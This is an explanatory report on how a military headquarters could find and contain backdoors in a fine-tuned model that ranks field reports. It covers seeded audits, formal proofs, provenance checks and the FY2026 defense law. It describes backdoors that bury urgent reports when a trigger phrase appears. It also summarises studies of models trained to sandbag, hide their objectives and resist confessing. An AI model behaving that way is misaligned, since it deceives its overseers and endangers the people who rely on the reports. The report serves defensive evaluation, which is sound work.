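Continuous delivery, in which developers release updates as soon as automated tests pass, is forbidden for nuclear-critical software because it would bypass the independent verifiers. Any change to that software restarts certification. A headquarters that followed this rule would have to repeat the whole review for each new weights file, which would be hard to do within a 30-day target.

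### Learning assurance

Aviation regulators have been working on ways to certify machine learning without tracing requirements to code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. In a 2024 concept paper, the agency shifts much of the checking to the data and the training process. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data cover them, and documents how it trained the model. Tests on separate data then show whether the model generalizes, and another check shows whether the version installed in the aircraft still behaves like the trained model.

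The purpose is to find and correct errors in the learning process. EASA treats deliberate attacks as an information security matter. Applicants have to identify security risks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, and show that their countermeasures work. This goes beyond what DO-178C requires, but it is not a test for a backdoor in a finished model.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been drafting a similar process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee started with models that stop learning before they go into service. Aviation generally handles sabotage through separate security standards such as DO-326A, so a developer could fully comply with a machine-learning safety standard and still deliver a model that an insider had poisoned.

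Reviewing the data could still catch some attacks. Suppose 250 of the contractor's 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, and independent reviewers check the grades on a random 1,000 of the 100,000. They would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. They would probably take it for an ordinary grading mistake, since it would look like an urgent report with a low grade. But they could search the full dataset for other urgent reports with low grades and look for a phrase they share. As before, a dishonest contractor could leave the poisoned examples out of the data it gives reviewers.

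### What proofs can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a property for every input within a stated range. For a long time, it was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write such proofs for ordinary software on a much larger scale. The user does not have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks every step. People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they care about.

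The headquarters could use such proofs for the code around the ranking model. One proof could show that every incoming report appears in the ranked list exactly once. Another could show that the software picks reports for the analysts' weekly random check without using the model's scores, so even a backdoored model could not keep a report out of that sample. The program that checks the weights file's fingerprint before loading it would also be a good candidate.

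Proofs about networks themselves are more limited. In 2017 Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex and used it to prove properties of networks for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" always stays below a certain value when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Each network had only 300 units, but since each unit can be on or off, there are about 10^90 possible patterns, and the method has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

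Later tools work on larger networks, mostly classifiers of images. They typically prove that small changes to one particular image x do not change the answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest change that the proof covers. It does not apply to other images, or to a trigger that changes a few pixels by more than ε.

For the ranking model, a more useful statement would concern an urgent report r and every possible phrase t of up to three tokens:

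score(r + t) ≥ s

where s is a score high enough for analysts to read the report. A proof of this would rule out every trigger that short for that report, without anyone having to guess it. But the statement should be false even for a clean model, since adding "false alarm" to a report ought to lower its score. Analysts would have to list all the legitimate exceptions first. They would also need a separate proof for each report, because "urgent" has no mathematical definition that would let one proof cover them all.

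If these problems could be solved, requiring a proof would stop a backdoored model that passes every efficient scan, because the statement to be proved would be false and so have no valid proof. The headquarters could reject any model submitted without a proof, much as the Air Force decertifies a component when it cannot rule out tampering. At present, this would mean rejecting honest contractors' language models too, so the headquarters could apply the rule only to something much simpler, such as a short hand-written program that sends every report mentioning a chemical attack to an analyst.

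## Planting known triggers to measure the testers and the system

A headquarters that cannot demand proof that a model has no backdoor can still measure how often its own inspectors would miss one. In a seeded audit, one team plants backdoors in some copies of a model, and another team tries to identify those copies. TrojAI used sealed test models to test detection software this way. A seeded audit tests a whole inspection team, including its judgment, under the deadline it works to. The headquarters can also measure how much harm a backdoor would do by running an exercise with a compromised model and counting the urgent reports that nobody reads.

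### What seeded audits have found

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an early seeded audit of a language model. They trained a model to cheat for high rewards and conceal the cheating, then had blinded teams with different kinds of access investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions.

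Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The audit also included no harmless models designed to raise false alarms, so teams faced no penalty for being too suspicious.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added such decoys. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can. Their red team fine-tuned two models to sandbag unless the input contained a password, and prepared three harmless models, two of them with odd habits. Three or four inspectors had the weights of all five models and a small reference model. They spent 160 person-hours on questioning the models, reading their answers and measuring internal activity, and then another 80 in which they could also train the models. This is how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

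| Model | What the red team had done | After 160 hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to sandbag on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to sandbag on one kind of hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless: made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless: made it switch languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless: added layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

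The inspectors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, so flipping coins would have done better on average. After the first phase, they were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy and almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was a copy of their own reference model with some inert layers added. Taylor and colleagues think the inspectors probably overstated their confidence, but the verdicts would have been bad at any level of confidence.

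In the second phase, training Cedar on a single correct answer exposed it by restoring its full performance. The inspectors ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking task, where later analysis suggests it would have worked. This training would not help with the ranking model, which already performs well on ordinary reports. Cedar and Oak also misbehaved by default, so the inspectors could see the bad behavior from the start. An inspector checking whether the ranking model buries reports has to find the trigger phrase before seeing anything wrong.

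The models built by Lamerton and Roger are closer to that case. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme action in favor of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. This worked in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition. Auditors could only exchange text with the models. With fixed sets of prompts, they detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew the condition that activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 5 of 30 attempts on one model.

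A headquarters usually has a good idea of who would benefit from a buried report, so its inspectors would start with the more useful clue. But they cannot question a model that returns only a score, and they also need clean models for comparison. In one test, an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition. The smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 40% of audits, and the untrained original did so in 70%.

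### How much the rate depends on what was planted

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human inspectors with an AI agent, partly because people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answers. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the hidden behavior.

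The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this rate to 58.0%. Some tools lowered it, including summaries from an automated auditing program, which reduced it to 30.9% because the agent relied on them and explored less. Tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. The headquarters should therefore measure how well its inspectors perform when they use their tools on whole models, and not judge a team by the quality of its scanner.

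These rates are generous because the agent knew that every model had a planted behavior, and it had ten guesses. The set included no clean models, so nobody could calculate the agent's false alarm rate.

A model may reveal something about its trigger even if nobody trained it to reproduce the text that contained the trigger, which is encouraging for anyone looking for one. In one test, a model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by conversation. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on a version trained on example conversations, because the model invented users from Anthropic. During that training, the researchers had counted only errors in the model's own replies, not in the user's messages.

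The most important result for a certifier is how much the agent's success rate depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the same 14 behaviors from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. A headquarters that planted only the easier kind would expect its inspectors to succeed more than twice as often as they would against the harder kind.

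### A seeded audit of the ranking model

The headquarters could run its own audit as follows:

1. A red team fine-tunes 120 copies of the published base model on the graded reports. It plants a different backdoor in each of 60 copies.
2. It gives the other 60 harmless habits that an inspector might mistake for backdoors, such as ranking reports about training exercises low.
3. A referee from neither team numbers the copies at random and keeps the list of altered ones.
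4. The inspectors examine each copy with the tools and time they would have for a real delivery, and state how likely it is to have a backdoor.
5. The referee counts the misses and the false alarms.

Decoys can also go inside the altered copies. Khilar trained models to behave honestly on phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording, and gave the method no credit for picking one of those phrases. Otherwise a method could score well just by detecting that a phrase had received special training.

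If the inspectors catch all 60 backdoors, the zero-failure bound on their miss rate is about 5%, since 0.951^60 ≈ 0.05. With three misses, the bound rises to about 12%. A small audit gives much less information. Even if the inspectors in the sandbagging study had caught both altered models, their miss rate could have been as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, five of them from a practice round, and single team of inspectors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

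This calculation means little unless the 60 backdoors differ from one another. Sixty successes against the same phrase would mostly show that the inspectors can find that phrase. Even with 60 different backdoors, the 5% applies only to backdoors like those the red team planted. The red team can vary the triggers, payloads and training methods and copy published tricks for evading scanners, but it cannot draw a random sample from what real attackers will do. At a minimum, the red team should not report to the inspectors' manager, who would have a reason to prefer easy backdoors.

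The human inspectors in the sandbagging study spent 48 person-hours per model over the two phases. At that rate, auditing 120 copies would take 5,760 hours, or almost three years of one person's work. Audits by an AI agent are much easier to repeat, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent more than 11,000 times. The headquarters could have an agent examine all the copies and people examine a dozen, as long as it reports the two detection rates separately.

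Most of this work can happen before the contractor delivers anything, so it need not take time out of a 30-day test period. But the headquarters would have to repeat at least part of the audit when it moves to a new base model, because the old miss rate may not apply.

### The Pentagon's two stages of cyber testing

Even a very good inspection team will miss some backdoors, so the headquarters also needs to know what happens if one gets through. Pentagon cyber testers have a two-step routine for this kind of question. They first run a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, working openly with the system's owners to find as many weaknesses as they can. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a red team attacks the system as a real enemy would while an ordinary unit uses it to carry out a mission. Testers record whether the defenders notice, how they respond and whether the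 unit still completes the mission.

DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program uses similar methods on military commands and their networks. Of its events in fiscal year 2025, 16 measured effects on missions during exercises, and 12 were cooperative assessments, joint sessions of attackers and defenders, or tabletop exercises. The program has grown since fiscal year 2022, when it conducted 49 assessments, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. That year DOT&E complained of persistent shortages of red team staff and resources, and in 2025 it again wrote that the red teams need more.

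Several of the 2025 findings apply to a test of the ranking model. Commands were cautious about simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, and mostly allowed controlled, low-impact effects. A commander would probably be at least as reluctant to let testers bury reports during real operations. Assessors often found gaps in how units report and respond to cyber incidents, including on highly classified networks. An analyst who finds an urgent report at the bottom of the ranking has to know whom to tell, and that person has to consider sabotage as well as a software fault.

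DOT&E found that Navy ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them. It credits a cyber defense team that worked with the ships and sent out instructions before each assessment. Some of the increase may have come from crews knowing that a test was near. Still, written instructions take little effort to prepare, and the headquarters could give its analysts a page on what to do when they find a buried report.

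The rules for developmental testing have also changed. A manual that took effect on February 25, 2026 covers cyber testing of all the department's systems throughout their lives, including updates after fielding (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Testers must evaluate whether a system can prevent, detect, analyze and recover from cyber events. These rules could apply to the ranking model even though DOT&E probably would not oversee it. The manual also puts more emphasis on supply chain risk and requires more staff and money.

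### Running the headquarters with a compromised model

In the cooperative stage, everyone at the headquarters would know that the model gives low rankings to reports containing a certain phrase. They could check whether the system keeps low-ranked reports, whether analysts can search them, and how long it takes to switch to an earlier model. In the adversarial stage, the analysts would not know when the test was happening. Testers would add urgent exercise reports containing the phrase to the traffic and count how many an analyst reads within, say, six hours.

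If the testers do this 60 times and analysts recover every report, the bound on the miss rate is again about 5%. In an offensive with 2,000 urgent reports containing the phrase, up to about 100 reports could still be lost. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 trials without a miss.

Testers have to spread the trials over different days, shifts and phrases. If they insert all 60 reports on one afternoon with the same phrase, an analyst who discovers the first may search for that phrase and find the other 59, and the 60 detections would then count as only one success.

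The reports could come to light in three ways, and testers should measure each separately.

**Analysts.** Analysts might learn of an event from a phone call or another report and then look for the missing report. How often this happens depends on their habits and workload, so nobody can estimate it without a trial.

The headquarters could run an older or simpler ranking program from a different supplier and have analysts read any report that this program ranks high but the model ranks very low. If the second program ranks 80% of urgent reports high, this would recover about 1,600 of the 2,000 urgent reports. Analysts would also have to read reports on which the two programs disagree harmlessly, about 27 a day if these make up 1% of the traffic.

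**Spot checks.** Suppose analysts read a random 1% of the low-ranked reports. If the model buries 2,000 urgent reports evenly over a week, the analysts have a 94% chance of reading at least one on the first day. Over the whole week, they would read only about 20 of the 2,000. So spot checks are likely to reveal an attack, but they recover few reports unless somebody acts on the first discoveries. Testers should time how long it takes analysts to notice the phrase the buried reports share, search for it and recover the rest.

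With realistic recovery rates, a 60-trial test will rarely have no misses. If the second program were the only safeguard and analysts recovered 48 of the 60 reports, the true miss rate could be as high as about 30%. A commander could use this number to decide whether reports that units mark as urgent should bypass the ranking.

### Payloads too slight for anyone to notice

An attacker could hide a report by moving it below the point where analysts usually stop reading, without sending it to the bottom of the list. If analysts usually read the first 300 reports each day, the model could move a report from 50th place to 400th. Spot checks of the lowest-ranked reports would miss it, and the second program might not disagree strongly enough to raise a flag. An analyst who found the report would see an ordinary misjudgment. Cedar went unnoticed at first in much the same way, because its red team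 had trained it to make the mistakes of an honest but weaker model.

Average miss rates would not help much either. Suppose the model normally misses 5% of urgent reports but misses 20% of those with the phrase, and 10% of urgent reports contain it. The overall miss rate would rise from 5% to 6.5%, which could easily be normal weekly variation.

Testers should therefore repeat the exercise with weaker and weaker payloads until analysts stop noticing. The headquarters could then say, for instance, that it recovers most reports that fall to the bottom half of the ranking but few that fall by 350 places. For payloads too weak for analysts to notice, it has to judge how much harm the delay could do, since a report warning of an ambush that night may be worthless if it is read a day late.

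### Handling models with known backdoors

Testers can run a consequence test without a backdoored model by adding a few lines of code between the model and the analysts' screens. The code lowers the score of any report on a list, and testers can switch it off at once. The analysts see the same result as they would with a backdoored model, but there is no dangerous weights file that somebody might later field by mistake. Testers can also restrict the list to exercise reports so that no real warning gets lost.

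A seeded audit requires copies of the model with altered weights, and these look just like the real model. The headquarters should record each copy's cryptographic fingerprint and block the copies from loading on the system that serves the analysts. The copies may also have memorized parts of the field reports, so they need the same protection as the reports. Unlike Taylor and colleagues, a headquarters could not publish its models for other researchers.

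The results are sensitive too, since an attacker could use a list of the backdoors that inspectors missed to decide what to build. DOT&E gives classified results to the owners of the networks it assesses. The Army has begun to examine the security of its own test organizations and will be the first service to do so. The examination includes checks on buildings and networks and a test of whether staff fall for phishing messages.

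Finally, the red team's members learn how to sabotage the model and may have access to the version that will be fielded. The Pentagon's cyber red teams raise a similar problem. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that a Pentagon instruction defines these teams' authority, provides for checks on their qualifications and assigns responsibility for evaluating the risks of their work. The headquarters could adopt comparable rules and keep anyone who plants backdoors for an audit away from the weights it will field.

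## What provenance requirements add

Scans and seeded audits examine a finished model. The headquarters can also ask for the model's provenance, the verifiable record of where its data, code and weights came from and who changed them. Reese and colleagues recommend such checks but also write that no single organization can practically vet all the outside data and models it uses.

Several parties help produce the ranking model. A developer collects public text, trains a base model on it and publishes the weights. The contractor downloads them and fine-tunes the model on 100,000 graded reports. An engineer then compresses the fine-tuned model so it can run on the headquarters' machines. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps, and each kind of record covers only some of them.

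### Hashes and signatures

A file's cryptographic hash is a short number computed from its contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same one. If the headquarters knows the correct hash and computes the same number from its copy just before loading the model, nobody has edited the file since the correct hash was computed. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often also replace the hash posted next to it.

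A digital signature closes this gap. The contractor signs the hash, and the headquarters checks the signature with the contractor's public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the signature also covers the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes.

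In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the kind of attack that signatures are good at stopping. In *PoisonGPT*, it edited the weights of an open model from the research group EleutherAI so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. A user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the file, but one who checked only for a valid signature might have accepted it, because the impostor could have signed it as "EleuterAI".

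A signature shows that the weights have not changed since signing, but they could have been poisoned before then. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the software company SolarWinds and inserted malicious code while its servers were building an update. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, so it passed every signature check, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. If an insider at the contractor poisons the ranking model before the contractor signs it, the model will still pass the headquarters' signature check.

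Compression also creates a new file with a new hash, which the contractor's signature does not cover. Whoever compresses the model has to sign the result, and the headquarters needs evidence that the new file came from the one the contractor signed.

### Records of each step

An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody made a file. The in-toto system, developed at New York University, links attestations into a chain:

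1. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one.
2. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out.
3. The buyer checks that the right people signed and that the files coming out of each step are the ones that went into the next.

This rules out swapping a file between steps, for example while the fine-tuned model waits on a server to be compressed, but it does not stop an authorized person from acting maliciously within a step.

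SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a buyer can trust such records. At the first build level, the producer describes how it made the file. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the description. At the third, the service also keeps its signing key from the people running the build. If the contractor fine-tuned the model on a service at the third level, an engineer could not edit the weights afterward and pass them off as the service's output.

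The engineer could still give the service poisoned examples, and the service would record their hash correctly. SLSA also doesn't require the list of inputs to be complete, so training code could download unrecorded examples during the run.

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression program used on most Linux systems, shows that provenance requirements only partly protect against an insider. The attacker spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer with the authority to sign releases. One part of the backdoor was a script included in the release but not in the public source code. A requirement to build releases only from that source would have kept the script out. The attacker hid the rest of the malicious code in test files and added them openly to the public source from an authorized account, so no record of the build would have marked them as suspicious.

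### Lists of ingredients

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets and software, with their versions. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024, respectively. Such a list protects an honest contractor from using a component that others already know to be bad. If somebody later discovers a backdoor in a base model, every buyer with a bill of materials can check whether its models descend from it.

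A bill of materials doesn't help against a backdoor that nobody knows about, and a dishonest contractor can leave things out. But the headquarters can check some entries itself, such as the base model. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so if the contractor named the wrong base model, the delivered weights would probably differ greatly from that model's.

A data manifest goes further and records a hash for each item in a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed why this matters in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some large image datasets are only lists of links, and the images can change after someone compiles the list. The researchers found that many of the linked domain names had expired and were for sale. For $60, an attacker in 2022 could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known datasets.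 A hash next to each link would let a developer reject any image that had changed, but this check would also reject images that a website had harmlessly resized.

The manifest rules out later changes to the data but not poison that the data already contained. If an attacker had published the 250 documents from the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues before the developer collected its text, the manifest would list all 250 with correct hashes.

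Training logs record the settings, the random seeds, the order of the examples and the model's error during training. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can poison small image models trained on clean data just by choosing the order of the examples. A log can rule out this attack if the contractor has to commit to a random seed before training and use it to set the order. But the contractor writes the log, and the log alone doesn't show that training happened as recorded.

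### Thompson's compiler

Programmers ran into a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code into the machine code a computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. Change a compiler's source code so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a password known only to the attacker.
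2. Change it further so that whenever it translates a compiler, it inserts both of these changes.
3. Translate the altered source once, install the resulting compiler, and restore the original source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one is also corrupted. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

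David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and gave a formal proof of it in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code, and T is an unrelated compiler.

1. Translate S with T. The result, X, is a compiler whose machine code differs from A's but which should behave the way S specifies.
2. Translate S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
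3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden addition and was compiled from S, the two files should be identical. If it does have one, they will differ, unless T has a matching addition aimed at this compiler. So T does not have to be trustworthy in general. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it detected one that had been corrupted with Thompson's attack.

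A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, and somebody still has to read that code. This was enough for Wheeler because programmers can read source code and recognize a secret password. For a model, the training data and training program are the counterpart of source code, and the weights are the counterpart of machine code. To copy Wheeler's method, a headquarters would have to reproduce the weights exactly and then recognize poison in the data.

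Training data can be impossible to judge by reading if another model helped write it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists developed the same preference, although they never mentioned owls. The preference carried over only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones. The experiments passed on general traits, not behaviors tied to a trigger, but if the contractor uses a language model to produce extra training examples, the headquarters should also want to know where that model came from.

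### Checking the training itself

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A training run adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. The tiny differences grow over thousands of steps, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

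A training run can often be repeated exactly on the same type of chip, with the same software and the right settings. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, also achieved this across different types of Nvidia chips. In their method, the trainer calculates at higher precision, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the close cases, so that the checker can round them the same way. They tested this on models with up to 117 million weights.

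Proof-of-learning, introduced by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues in 2021, accepts small differences instead. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the examples and settings used in between. A checker starts from one saved copy W_t, repeats the next k steps to get W′, and accepts if

‖W′ − W_(t+k)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is a little larger than the differences that rounding normally causes. The checker repeats only a few stretches, chosen from those where the weights moved most, so checking costs much less than training.

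Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and argued that faking a training record would take at least as much work as real training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues disproved this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). Their attacker starts with the finished weights, invents a series of earlier ones, and slightly alters the training examples so that each invented step passes the check. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues found attacks that took less work and succeeded under many settings of the check. They concluded that proving such a check secure requires a better theory of how training works.

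Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address the question the headquarters cares about, whether the trainer used the declared data. Their method, proof-of-training-data, relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. The checker tests whether a saved copy of the model shows this advantage on the examples the training record lists just before that copy. The trainer must also derive the starting weights and data order from agreed random numbers. Together, these checks caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research.

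This test is better at exposing declared examples that the trainer never used than a few undeclared ones that the trainer added. To catch the added examples, the checker has to repeat the training. Suppose the contractor's record divides the training into 100 stretches and an insider put the poisoned examples into one of them. A checker who repeats ten stretches at random has a 90% chance of missing the poisoned one. If the comparison is only approximate, the insider can also try to keep the poison's effect below δ.

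The headquarters could realistically repeat all of the fine-tuning, but not the original training. Meta reported that it took 1.46 million chip-hours to train its 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens. The contractor's 100,000 reports, at 500 tokens each, contain 50 million tokens, so one pass over them should take about five hours on a single chip of the same kind. Repeating the original training would take that chip 167 years. The headquarters also couldn't get the original training data, since few developers publish it. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception and releases the training data, code and intermediate weights for its OLMo models.

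A contractor that doesn't want to reveal its data could in principle supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such proofs for training. On a network with 10 million weights, each training step on 16 examples took about 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, proving one pass over 100,000 examples would take about 65 days, and an 8-billion-weight model is 800 times larger than that network.

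Suppose the headquarters divides its 1% suspicion among the ways a backdoor could have got in. In this made-up split, it assigns 0.2 percentage points to tampering after the contractor signed the file, 0.4 to undeclared examples or edited weights at the contractor, 0.2 to poison in the declared examples, and 0.2 to the base model.

| Check | What it rules out | Probability of a backdoor afterward |
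|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Checking the contractor's signature before loading | Tampering after signing | 0.8% |
| Also repeating the fine-tuning and getting identical weights | Undeclared examples, edited weights | 0.4% |

Someone who reads the declared examples might find the poison in them, which would leave the 0.2% from the base model. Poisoned public text passes every check described here, because the developer collected the text honestly, the hashes match, the log is accurate, and anyone who repeats the training gets the same weights with the same backdoor.

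A headquarters that has repeated the fine-tuning could also field its own copy of the model, and would then need the contractor's version only to check whether the contractor had been honest.

### What the law requires

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, has four sections that bear on a model's provenance. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which a weights file contains code that runs when somebody loads it. It must also set standards for testing and auditing AI systems to protect them from unauthorized manipulation.

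In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress ordered a security framework that covers data poisoning and adversarial tampering, and told the Pentagon to make contractors follow it. The section applies to everyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon, so it would cover the ranking model's contractor. Its definition of the technology includes weights, training data and training methods.

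*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* bans AI made by DeepSeek or its Chinese funder, High Flyer. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to develop a standard way to assess models, including requirements for documenting how developers made them.

| Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt the cybersecurity policy | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | August 31, 2026 |
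| 1513 | Develop the framework and put it into contracts | None, but a status update was due June 16, 2026 |
| 1532 | Remove DeepSeek's and High Flyer's AI | January 17, 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | June 1, 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |

These sections do not require the Pentagon to publish the policy, the status update or the August report. The three documents do not appear to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadlines. None of the four sections mentions signatures, attestations or bills of materials. The Pentagon could require them under section 1513, but it could also settle for general rules about passwords and network security.

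Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the section 1513 framework on existing programs where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. But that program is itself changing. The Pentagon suspended its next phase on July 13, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that one reason was the trouble businesses had in meeting the existing standards. In September, officials were still reviewing industry's comments on how to reform the program, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

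Section 1513 also tells the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favor speed, because Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, is more hopeful about security in particular. Kraus thinks Congress and the Pentagon largely agree on it, and points out that Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using AI securely.

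The documentation rules in section 1533 could be the most useful for finding backdoors, because an inspector who has the training data and settings can repeat the fine-tuning. But the Pentagon only has to assess "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A ranking model used by 60 analysts would not qualify, however many reports it controlled. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most consequential systems may have few users. For now, the headquarters would have to write its own contract terms to get signed files, the fine-tuning examples and everything needed to repeat the run.

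### Who made the model, and how

Section 1532 restricts AI models according to who made them. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* compares it to a provision of the fiscal year 2019 authorization act that banned telecommunications equipment from companies such as Huawei. Contractors may not use DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI to perform Pentagon contracts, so the ranking model's contractor also could not use DeepSeek-R1 to write training examples for the model. The Secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

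For AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the text passed by Congress only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against those that pose a risk. Unless such guidance exists, a contractor may start from one of the open-weight Qwen models made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the ban by describing it as also covering systems from those four countries.

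There is a good case for such rules. A buyer can easily check a developer's name, even when a hidden trigger is impossible to find. A hostile government can pressure companies in its territory, which may be unable to refuse. The developer of a base model also has the best opportunity to plant a backdoor, because it controls the data, training and weights, and buyers can rarely repeat its work. If much of the headquarters' suspicion is about the developer, choosing a different one reduces that suspicion more than any available scan.

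But a model's country of origin is only a rough guide to its risk. Developers everywhere train on much of the same public text, so an attacker who poisons a popular website reaches both American and Chinese models. The ban is also hard to apply to models derived from banned ones. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, but it is unclear whether this includes a DeepSeek model that an American company has fine-tuned. The headquarters would need a reliable bill of materials to know that a model was derived this way.

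The government can also exclude a supplier by designating it a supply-chain risk. The statute for national security systems, section 3252 of Title 10, defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function", among other things. That is a fair description of a backdoor, but the government can designate a supplier without finding one. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the dispute stemmed largely from the company's restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. A headquarters should not treat a designation as evidence about a supplier's model weights, or the lack of a designation as evidence that the weights are free of backdoors.

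Sections 1513 and 1533 contain rules about how a supplier makes a model. These rules apply to trusted suppliers too and produce evidence that inspectors can use after an incident. If the headquarters discovers that the model buries reports that contain a certain phrase, signed records could show which examples contained the phrase and whose account added them. The rules also add cost and delay, and small contractors may be unable to afford the paperwork. Another limitation is that a supplier can keep perfect records of a process that began with poisoned data.

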